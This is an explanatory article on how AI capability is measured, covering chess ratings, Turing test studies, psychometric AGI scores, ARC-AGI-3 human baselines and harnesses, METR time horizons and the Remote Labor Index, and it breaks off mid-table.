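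In his 2015 talk *Skill Assessment Versus Prediction in Game Play and Cheating Detection*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan put the best chess engines on desktop computers at 3200 or more on every rating list, and at 3380 on the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL). Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, was rated 2850. If the human and engine scales matched, Carlsen would be expected to score about 4.5% against the 3380-rated engine. But humans and engines rarely play each other, so an error in matching the scales could shift every engine's rating by the same amount, changing the claimed gap between engines and humans without affecting the engines' ranking.

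Regan also describes a unit for such distances that the psychologist László Mérő devised. One step is the rating gap at which the better player scores 75%, or about 200 points. In chess, a champion rated 2800 is eleven steps above an adult beginner rated 600, and Regan guesses that the range in Go is twenty steps or more. The top chess engine of 2015 was about three steps above the champion, roughly a quarter of the distance between the champion and a beginner.

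Elo ratings may have a ceiling near perfect play. Suppose an engine draws 90% of its games against a perfect player and loses the other 10%. The perfect player scores 55%, so its rating is only about 35 points higher. Regan wondered in 2015 whether the ceiling was near 3500. CCRL has since listed engines above 3600, so either the ceiling is higher or the scale has shifted. Draws have become so common between top engines that some organisers start games from unbalanced positions and let each engine play both sides. This produces more decisive games, but the rating then partly measures skill in positions that players would normally avoid.

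Judging a player by results is also slow. Regan points out that a hundred games is a lot for one person in a year, while a good election poll needs about 1,200 responses. His method rates the moves instead. A strong engine evaluates the legal moves in each position. A statistical model, fitted to many games by players of known rating, then estimates how often players at each level choose the best move, a slightly worse one or a serious error. Given a new set of games, the model finds the rating at which the player's choices would be most typical. The method leaves out the opening moves, which players often know by heart, and positions where one side is already winning easily.

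A hundred games may contain three thousand usable decisions, so the method can give some indication of a player's strength from far fewer games than ordinary ratings need. It doesn't depend on who the opponents were, so it can compare players who never met, even from different periods. It also accounts for the alternatives in each position, so a player gets little credit for finding an obvious move. Regan uses it to detect cheating. If a player rated 2300 chooses moves typical of a 2900 player for a whole tournament, a computer may have been helping.

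The method has trouble with players who choose an inferior move because it will confuse a particular opponent. More seriously, the judging engine has to be better than the player. If it shares the player's blind spot, it will rate the same blunders as good moves, as one Go program might when checking how another handles rings of stones. If the player is stronger than the engine, the method will count some of the player's best moves as errors. The strongest engine in the world has no better judge, except in the few positions that tablebases cover.

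## Tests borrowed from the study of human minds

No contest measures general intelligence the way a chess match measures skill at chess, so researchers have borrowed tests that philosophers and psychologists devised with people in mind. The most famous, the Turing test, was adapted from a game in which a player questions a hidden man and woman and guesses which is which.

### Turing's imitation game

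In 1950 the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game for three players. An interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman who are out of sight, then says which is which. The man tries to pass for the woman, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing imagined a machine taking the man's part and asked whether the interrogator would "decide wrongly as often" as before.

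In the same paper, Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this was a separate prediction about machines around the year 2000, though people often mistake it for the test's pass mark. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) traces a well-known false claim to this confusion. In 2014 the organisers of a contest used the 70% figure to announce that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, which posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, had passed.

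Most modern versions of the Turing test leave out the man and the woman. An interrogator talks to a person and a machine, both claiming to be human, and the machine passes if the interrogator does no better than chance at telling them apart.

For *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) recruited 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, the interrogator chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for up to five minutes, then chose which was human. Some models received only a short instruction to seem human and some background information. Others also received the persona of an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Some games used ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators could spot a weak machine. The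 researchers later ran 15-minute games with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn.

The table shows how often interrogators chose the machine as the human. Guessing would give 50%.

| AI system | Students, 5 minutes | Prolific, 5 minutes | Prolific, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
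| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | – |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | – |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |

All three models with a persona passed, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person in nearly three out of four games. Without the persona, GPT-4.5 and Llama failed with the students.

Temtsin and colleagues got the opposite result when they followed Turing's description more closely. They ran both of his games 37 times each in a laboratory in New Zealand, with no time limit. Interrogators mistook the man for the woman in 21 games, or about 57%. By Turing's comparative standard, a machine would have to fool interrogators at about that rate, but GPT-4 Turbo fooled them in one of its 37 games.

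They suggest that short time limits may explain the earlier passes, but the evidence for this is weak. In their own data, game length did not predict whether the interrogator was right, and the models in Jones and Bergen's study still passed after 15 minutes. The model and its prompt seem a more likely explanation, since GPT-4 Turbo was an older model and its prompt asked for both formal language and frequent grammatical mistakes.

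In a third study, which had no time limit, ChatGPT 5.2 passed in Finnish. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, had expected it to fail, because models see much less Finnish than English in training and everyday Finnish differs markedly from the written language. After games of 30 to 100 minutes, 17 judges identified the human correctly, 16 chose the machine and 3 were undecided. The model had written its own role instructions, so the pass did not depend on a persona that researchers had designed. But 36 games are too few to show that the machine was indistinguishable from people, because judges who would be right about two-thirds of the time in a longer series could also have produced this result.

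### Why passing did not settle the question

Turing imagined interrogators asking about chess, arithmetic and poetry, but in Jones and Bergen's study, interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12% of games. Most made small talk, and they often based their verdicts on how the witness wrote. Interrogators who judged a witness to be human because it did *not* know something were unusually likely to be right.

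To pass the imitation game, a highly capable machine has to hide abilities that people lack. If it multiplies two ten-digit numbers instantly, the judge will know it is a machine. A system could therefore fail because it is too good, and since the best possible result is to seem human, the game cannot show that a system is superhuman.

The outcome also depends on what judges expect of people and machines. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was rude or sarcastic and they expected an AI to be polite. In the Finnish study, judges who relied on language did worse than chance because they took slang as a sign of a person. GPT-4.5 could seem more human than actual humans because it matched the interrogators' idea of a person better than many people do.

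Jones and Bergen argue against the idea that the models passed with simple tricks. A trick might make a machine seem plausible by itself, they say, but in this design it has to seem more human than a real person in the next window. This defence is fair, although the real people had no advice on how to seem human. Jones and Bergen themselves wonder whether people would have done as well as GPT-4.5 if told to play an introverted 19-year-old. They conclude that the game measures humanlikeness more directly than intelligence. Segersven and Henttonen describe it as a test of whether a system can pass as a member of a particular group. In an earlier game among rock climbers, a language model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear.

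### How psychologists measure intelligence

Psychologists usually assess intelligence by giving people a battery, which is a set of separate tests such as defining words, repeating digits backwards or completing patterns. They then study how the scores relate to each other. This field is called psychometrics.

In 1904 Charles Spearman reported the correlation between different mental tests that defenders of general intelligence still cite, and proposed that a single underlying factor, *g* or general intelligence, explains it. According to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, one factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variation in people's scores across a battery. The correlations do not need to be very high to produce such a figure. If every pair of tests has the same correlation r (0 for no relation, 1 for a perfect one), the share of variation that the first factor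 captures in k tests is:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

With ten tests and a correlation of 0.4, the share is 46%.

Psychologists agree much more about the pattern than about its cause. Spearman thought of *g* as a kind of mental energy, and later researchers have linked it to processing speed or to a network in the brain. Others think the tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of smaller abilities, or because abilities help each other develop, as a good vocabulary helps a child learn from books. On these accounts, *g* is a useful summary, like an index of share prices, and does not cause anything. It still predicts school results and job performance fairly well.

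The Cattell–Horn–Carroll (CHC) theory arranges mental abilities in three layers. The top layer is general intelligence, or *g*. The middle layer contains broad abilities such as reasoning about new problems, acquired knowledge and processing speed. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as remembering which items go together. Researchers built the theory from over a century of test results, and the publishers of nearly all major intelligence tests now follow it.

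### A score out of 100 for AGI

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses CHC theory to score AI systems. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten domains worth up to ten points each, and splits each domain's points among narrower abilities. A system that scores all 100 points counts as an AGI.

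| Domain | What it includes | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, spotting errors | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, finding rules, planning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
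| Long-term memory storage | Learning new things and keeping them | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognising, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, reacting | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. One is to say whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, and another is to put nonsense words in alphabetical order. To test long-term memory storage, someone might ask the system about the ending of a draft novel it read the day before. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but scored zero for long-term memory storage.

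A system's score depends heavily on how an examiner treats workarounds. Developers often make up for a model's missing long-term memory by putting months of notes or an entire codebase into the text it reads before it answers. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "capability contortion", and argue that it hides the weakness and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Burnell and colleagues instead judge what a system achieves, whatever mechanism it uses. A system that keeps good notes and consults them reliably might therefore do badly on memory in the first framework and well in the second.

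Hendrycks and colleagues describe the adult who would score 100 as highly proficient across all the tested areas, from calculus to keeping a musical beat. Many well-educated adults would score lower, so a machine might match a typical one with a score below 100. Burnell and colleagues complain that existing efforts, including this one, lack robust comparisons with human performance.

The scale also stops at human level. GPT-5 already had all ten points for mathematics, so a later model could not score higher there even if it proved theorems that no mathematician could. In August 2026 the project page by Hendrycks and colleagues still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the well-known 57% is the score of a 2025 model and is weak evidence about later systems.

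### Averaging away a missing ability

Adding up the domain scores lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A system with 100% in nine domains and 0% in long-term memory storage gets a total of 90%, which sounds almost human-level. Hendrycks and colleagues give nearly the same example, say that such a system would have a form of amnesia, and recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

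Another option is to use a different kind of average. The ordinary (arithmetic) mean adds the ten scores and divides by ten. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. The harmonic mean divides ten by the sum of 1/score, and low scores pull it down even more. This table keeps nine domains at 100 and changes only the memory score.

| Memory score | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
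|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 63 | 9 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 91 |

The amnesia barely lowers the arithmetic mean. The geometric mean is too sensitive to tiny differences. Raising the memory score from 0 to 1, a difference no examiner can reliably detect, adds 63 points to the geometric mean, while raising it from 1 to 100 adds only 37.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, avoids choosing one mean by averaging over many. All three belong to a family with an adjustable exponent p:

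M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores. M(p) is the arithmetic mean when p is 1 and the harmonic mean when p is −1, and it approaches the geometric mean as p approaches 0. Fourati calculates M(p) for every p from −1 to 1 and takes the average as the "coherence" score. This score equals the arithmetic mean if a system scores the same in every domain, but falls well below it if the scores are uneven.

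| Model | Arithmetic mean | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 16 | 0 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 58 | 50 | 16 | 24 |

GPT-5's total here is one point higher than the figure Hendrycks and colleagues now give. Its geometric mean should be 0 because its storage score is 0, but Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks to keep the calculation from breaking down, which gives 16. Replacing them with one thousandth would have given 31. The coherence score is less sensitive to this choice and would still be about 22 with a true zero.

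Fourati argues that minds and machines are limited by their weakest parts, and that the stricter scores agree better with hard reasoning benchmarks, such as one on which GPT-5 Pro scored 18%. The agreement with benchmarks is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests are not on a common scale, and a harder benchmark would have agreed with a lower score. The argument about weakest parts is right for tasks that need every ability at once, but many tasks don't. A deaf professor might score zero for auditory processing, but nobody would conclude that the professor's general intelligence was zero. People rightly care more about a missing memory than a missing sense of rhythm, but no choice of mean reflects this, because it depends on how much each ability matters for the task.

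### Do machines have a general factor?

Psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean Spearman's factor, a pattern in how abilities vary together across a population, rather than a high average over ten domains. Looking for this pattern in machines therefore requires scores from many models. Krakauer collected scores for 39 language models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks, though 58% of the possible scores were missing.

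A general factor also appears in models' benchmark scores. Among the eight benchmarks with enough data, all 28 pairs were positively correlated. Nineteen models had scores on all five core benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One factor accounted for 90% of the variation in those scores, far more than in people's test scores.

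Much of this is due to progress over time, since newer models tend to be better at everything. Similarly, children with bigger feet know more words, because both increase with age. When Krakauer removed the trend over time, which is like comparing children of the same age, the share fell to 77%. An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac found 66% across 591 models. Models also learn from overlapping text, and developers deliberately improve them on known benchmarks, so a strong factor does not show that the models share a single mental capacity.

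The "fall" in the paper's title comes from comparing periods on four of the benchmarks.

| Period | Models | Share of variation in the first factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that developers first improved models mainly by making them bigger, which helped with everything, and later trained some specifically to reason at length, which helped more with hard mathematics and science. This is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. With only four models, even four unrelated benchmarks would typically produce a first factor that explains about 60% of the variation. When Krakauer instead added the models one by one in order of release, the first factor's share stayed above 90%.

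The paper also reports that once the general factor is removed, most benchmarks are negatively correlated, by −0.24 on average, and interprets this as a sign of underlying specialised abilities. Most of this negative correlation is a product of the arithmetic. The general factor is close to an average, so the remainders after subtracting it must roughly cancel out, and with five benchmarks this alone produces an average correlation of about −0.25. The groups that remain are more interesting. Competition mathematics grouped with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues' scheme would put both mathematics tests in one domain.

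Krakauer's data include no human scores on these benchmarks, so even a perfect general factor would only rank the models against each other. The analysis cannot show where the human level is.

### Ranking a machine against people

Burnell and colleagues' framework is meant to supply the missing human comparison. Eight of its ten faculties are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine the basic ones.

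In their protocol, researchers first test the system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it cannot have seen in training. An independent party checks the tasks and the results. A large sample of adults then does the same tasks under the same conditions. Finally, the researchers work out what percentage of the sample the system beats on each faculty, and publish the ten percentages as a profile with margins of error.

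The paper presents three hypothetical profiles but no results for real systems. Burnell and colleagues think existing benchmarks are not good enough, with large gaps in metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. They are working with academics on new ones.

They say that a system above the median on all ten faculties would match at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the people below the median differ from one faculty to the next. If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5, only one person in eleven is above the median on all ten. With no correlation, it would be about one in a thousand. The rule would therefore exclude most people, even though it sounds like "as good as an average person", and a machine could fail it while being as capable as many of the people it excludes.

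A system in the 99th percentile on everything would outdo almost anyone in the sample. But Burnell and colleagues warn that even a representative sample would miss some of what humans can do. A few thousand ordinary adults, for example, would probably not include a leading mathematician. The researchers would therefore want further tests before anyone drew conclusions from such a result.

### When the same score means different things

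Comparing people with machines on one scale requires measurement invariance, which means that a test measures the same thing in the same way in both groups. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) gives the formal condition:

F(x | w, v) = F(x | w)

Here x is the test score, w is the ability or trait the test is supposed to measure, v is the group, and F describes how likely each score is. The equation means that among test-takers with the same ability, knowing someone's group does not help predict their score.

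Suppose a person's expected score on a reasoning test is 20 plus 0.8 times their reasoning ability. A machine has seen similar questions in training, so its expected score is 60 plus 0.8 times its ability. An expected score of 76 then corresponds to an ability of 70 for the person but only 20 for the machine. The test could also understate the machine's ability, for instance if the machine reasons well but misreads the diagrams.

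Researchers can check for such differences by fitting the same statistical model to answers from many people and to answers from many machines, then comparing the fitted values. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests* (2025) reports that these values do not match for a personality test, and argues for tests made specifically for AI. Personality tests are especially open to this criticism, because it is unclear whether a language model has a personality. The finding doesn't show that ability tests fail too, but anyone who uses an ability test to compare people with machines assumes that it measures the same thing in both.

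The assumption matters more for some tests than others. A correct solution to a calculus problem is direct evidence that the system can solve that problem, however it found the solution. Repeating a list of digits is useless in itself, but psychologists test it because it indicates how much a person can hold in mind, which affects many other things the person does. A language model can repeat a long list because the digits are still in its input, so its perfect score may be no evidence of how well it does those other things.

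Hendrycks and colleagues defend human tests by arguing that people are the only existing example of general intelligence, and that decades of research have produced tests that isolate particular abilities. On a broad task, a system's strengths can hide weaknesses that a narrow test can expose. Their results support this to some extent. GPT-5 scored very well on mathematics but zero on storing memories, a gap that a mathematics benchmark would not have revealed.

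Psychologists design most tests to show how people differ, so they have little reason to test things that nearly everyone can do. For example, almost any healthy adult can remember a conversation from that morning, but a machine may not, and a battery that leaves out such abilities would miss the failure. Hendrycks and colleagues partly avoid this problem by including very easy tasks, but someone still has to think of each ability that people take for granted. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that some human faculties may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines already have abilities that people lack, such as sensing distances with lasers.

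Generalising from a few scores causes the most trouble. An employer can reasonably expect an applicant with excellent reasoning and vocabulary scores to learn the job and remember it the next week, because these abilities usually go together in people. But GPT-5 could earn full marks for reading, writing and mathematics and still retain nothing from its first day on the job.

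## Tests on tasks and paid work, and the claim that AGI has arrived

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by testing systems directly on the tasks that matter, including jobs that clients pay people to do. To judge from a score whether a system has reached human level, they also have to measure how well people do on the same tasks. In September 2026, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra beat the human baseline on a set of unfamiliar games, and two of the best-known AI executives said that AGI had arrived. But the same model matched a human professional on only about a fifth of a set of freelance projects.

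### Whose score counts as human

Many benchmarks have no human baseline, and those that do often give few details about it. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined the reports behind 101 benchmarks that test how well AI models understand images, and found that only 49 gave a human baseline. Of those, one stated how much time the people had, and one gave their screen resolution. Someone who has ten seconds to read a dense chart on a small screen will do worse than someone who has ten minutes and a large screen, so a model could beat the human score on such a benchmark mainly because the people had too little time.

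*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, covers most of these gaps. Developers who follow it state how many people took the test, what qualifications they had, how the developers recruited them, and what resources they could use. They also report any differences between the human test and the AI test. If there was no human baseline, they explain why and offer another point of reference.

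The number of people tested matters because small groups give uncertain averages. Suppose ten experts average 70% on a test, and their individual scores typically differ from that by 15 points. The true average for such experts could plausibly be from about 59% to 81%. A model that scores 75% has beaten the average of these ten people but may still be below the true average.

Pay affects the human baseline too, because people with little reason to persist will give up on hard problems. A low baseline may then reflect boredom more than inability. Paying people enough to keep trying makes human testing expensive, and the benchmark can become useless soon afterwards. Once the best systems score close to 100%, the benchmark is saturated, meaning that its scores no longer show which system is better.

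### How ARC-AGI-3 measures people

ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 puzzle games, has one of the best-documented human baselines. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, built the games to test how efficiently a player learns something new (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but gets no instructions and has to work out the rules and the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and they are turn-based, so quick reflexes don't help.

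The foundation switched to games partly because it suspected that models had trained heavily on puzzles like those in its two earlier benchmarks. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the benchmark's colour numbering in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation therefore published only 25 games and made the 110 private games harder and deliberately different from the public ones.

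The foundation tested members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, where 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. Each person received $115–140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. They had one attempt at each game, were prompted to finish after 20 minutes, and had to stop after 30. The foundation excluded the sessions of a few people who rushed through, skipping hard games to find easy ones. Half of the failed attempts lasted less than six minutes, so some players might have succeeded with a stronger incentive to continue.

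About ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. This is the basis for its statement that humans can solve 100% of ARC-AGI-3. The statement doesn't mean that any one person could solve all the games, or that most people could solve a typical one. A game that only one person in ten could solve would still have about a 26% chance of being kept.

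The results for the 25 public games, listed in ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, show how much difference this makes. All ten people who tried one game solved it, but only two of the twelve who tried another did. Across all 25, which are the easier games, players succeeded in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%.

The scoring compares the number of actions a system takes with the number people took:

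level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 115%

Here a is the number of actions the system used to complete the level, and the baseline h is the median number among players who completed it. Only actions that affect the game count, so thinking does not lower the score. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%.

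Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the fifth is worth 5/15. A system that matches the baseline on the first four levels and fails the last gets 10/15, or 67%. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so a system that finishes all five with half the usual number of actions still gets only 100%. The final score is the average over all games.

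The baseline originally came from the second-best player on each level. ARC Prize changed it to the median among players who completed the level, because a lucky early choice could set a standard that nobody else could reach by reasoning well. The median still excludes everyone who got stuck, so if only two of twelve people completed a level, the baseline comes from those two. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. So at least two scores on this benchmark could count as human-level, about 48% for the average tester and 100% for a typical player among those who succeeded.

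### One model, two scores

When the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the highest score by a leading AI model was 0.5%. The official test gave every company's model the same short prompt and no tools. Between actions, a model could keep only what it wrote in its replies.

OpenAI objected in July that this setup made its models look worse than they were. After each action, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again every turn. When the record of play exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, which summarises a long history. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text.

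ARC Prize then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways. In its standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter on 55 private games.

| Player | Games | Harness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
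| GPT-5.6 Sol | Private | Standard | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Standard | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Reasoning kept | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Private | Standard | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Private | Reasoning kept | 99.9% |
| Average human tester (OpenAI's estimate) | Public | None | 48% |

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says that TNW's own coverage did too, and that the like-for-like comparison, in the standard harness, is 62.7% against 7.8%. The harness affected Astra's score more than how long it reasoned. Without extended reasoning, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter, 34 points above its best result in the standard harness.

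The score from the standard harness is better for ranking different companies' models, because they all play under the same conditions. The Provider Adapter seems fairer for comparing a model with people, because human players could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier and didn't have to rely on written notes. ARC Prize still expects a future AGI to cope with the standard conditions. Even under those conditions, Astra scored higher than the average human tester had on easier games.

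A harness can also give misleading results if its designers build their own solutions into it. Before the launch, researchers at Duke University built a harness around three of the games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but the score stayed at 0% on a different one. There is less reason to suspect this problem with the Provider Adapter, because OpenAI uses the same two settings in its ordinary products. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built small libraries of search and planning programs for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results separately because the human testers had no such tools.

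When Astra kept its reasoning and ran at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI, because it thought an AI would need to explore much more even when it succeeded. Instead, once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

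Astra was efficient only in the number of actions it took. The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, or about $340 a game, while ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each attempt before bonuses. The action count also leaves out what a player learned before the game started. Chollet's definition of intelligence divides by prior experience as well, so Astra's result does not show that it learns as efficiently as a person by that definition.

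Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six effort settings in the Provider Adapter, so the benchmark is close to saturation there. ARC Prize had said at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, and it repeated this after Astra's result. It defines AGI as a system that can learn *any* skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The benchmark's games have fixed rules, definite goals and a small set of actions. Success at them is evidence of learning, but doctors and managers face problems whose rules change and whose goals are unclear.

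### Measuring difficulty in human hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, uses people to measure how difficult tasks are instead of setting a score to beat. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. The "human time" for most tasks is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If three people succeed in two, four and eight hours, it is four hours. AI agents then attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve to their results. One way to write it is:

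chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The system's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it should succeed half the time. With a horizon of two hours and b equal to 1, a system would succeed on 80% of half-hour tasks.

The horizon does not measure how long an AI can work on its own, and agents usually finish these tasks several times faster than people. A two-hour horizon also does not mean that the system has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at a third of the tasks of roughly that length, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

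METR's comparison group is much more skilled than the general public. Most of its members attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they average about five years' experience. But they are new to each project, so METR compares a two-hour task to what a new employee or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who knew the project well might need far less time, so a horizon in "expert hours" overstates an AI's ability compared with that of an experienced member of staff.

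Ignoring failed attempts biases the scale the other way. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the method, professionals completed only 286 of 558 attempts at the longer tasks. The human times include only the successful attempts, so a task that half the experts failed looks no harder than one they all finished, if the successful attempts took equally long. The horizons rose by 28–47% when ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026). ARC-AGI-3's baseline has a similar bias because it includes only people who succeeded, which makes a system look weaker than a comparison with everyone who tried would.

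Another difficulty is that the same proportional increase in the time a task takes people does not always make it harder for AI by the same amount. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

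The longest horizons are also the least certain. In January, METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks, but only 31 of them took people eight hours or more. The upper end of its range for Claude Opus 4.5 was still 2.3 times the central estimate. In March, METR (2026) noted that the choice of tasks alone often leaves an estimate uncertain by a factor of two in each direction, and that no task was longer than 30 hours. In May, it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If an estimate of 16 hours is uncertain by a factor of two, the true horizon could be anywhere from about eight to 32 hours.

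The trend is more reliable than any single estimate. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however he treated the human times. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the doubling time as four months. At this rate, a twofold error in a horizon estimate would shift the date when a system reached a given horizon by only four months.

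In November 2026, METR responded to the shortage of hard tasks with a new evaluation, described in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The evaluation includes much longer tasks and some that depend on judgement. In one judgement task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Neither task has an automatic check, unlike the coding problems on which developers can train a model by rewarding correct answers.

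The writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such charts with data from inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, his estimates of METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios are doubtful, because he inferred the longer horizons from a different index and some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Still, METR agrees that horizons are shorter on ordinary work. Its tasks are cleaner than that work, and it has found that agents do worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check is used.

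### Work that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on whole projects that people were paid to do. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) found in *Remote Labor Index* that the best agent could complete 2.5% of them in October 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the index contains 240 freelance projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. Scale AI, which built the index with the Center for AI Safety, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200. The average is about 25 hours because some projects are much larger.

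An AI agent gets the client's brief and does the whole project, which might be an architectural design, an animation or a web application. Human evaluators then compare the result with what a paid professional delivered. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines the automation rate as the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

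By November 2026 the best score had risen from 2.5% to 41.3%, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The same announcement gives about 21% for GPT-6 Astra.

Such a large rise doesn't require an equally large improvement in the underlying skills, because one serious flaw can spoil a whole project. Suppose each project had ten independent steps that all had to go right. A system that got each step right 69% of the time would complete about 2.5% of projects. Improving to about 92% per step would raise that to roughly 41%. This is also why an agent that seems impressive at each part of a job may rarely finish it.

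The human level on this index is not necessarily 100% either. If a second, equally skilled professional did every project, evaluators would sometimes prefer the first one's work, and with no ties the second would score about 50%. To find the human level, someone would need to commission a second set of human work and have evaluators judge it the same way.

### Why the same model gets such different marks

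GPT-6 Astra's scores on different tests show how little a percentage means on its own. Most of the scores in this table come from *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) by the AGI Society, an organisation of AGI researchers.

| Test | What full marks would mean | Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
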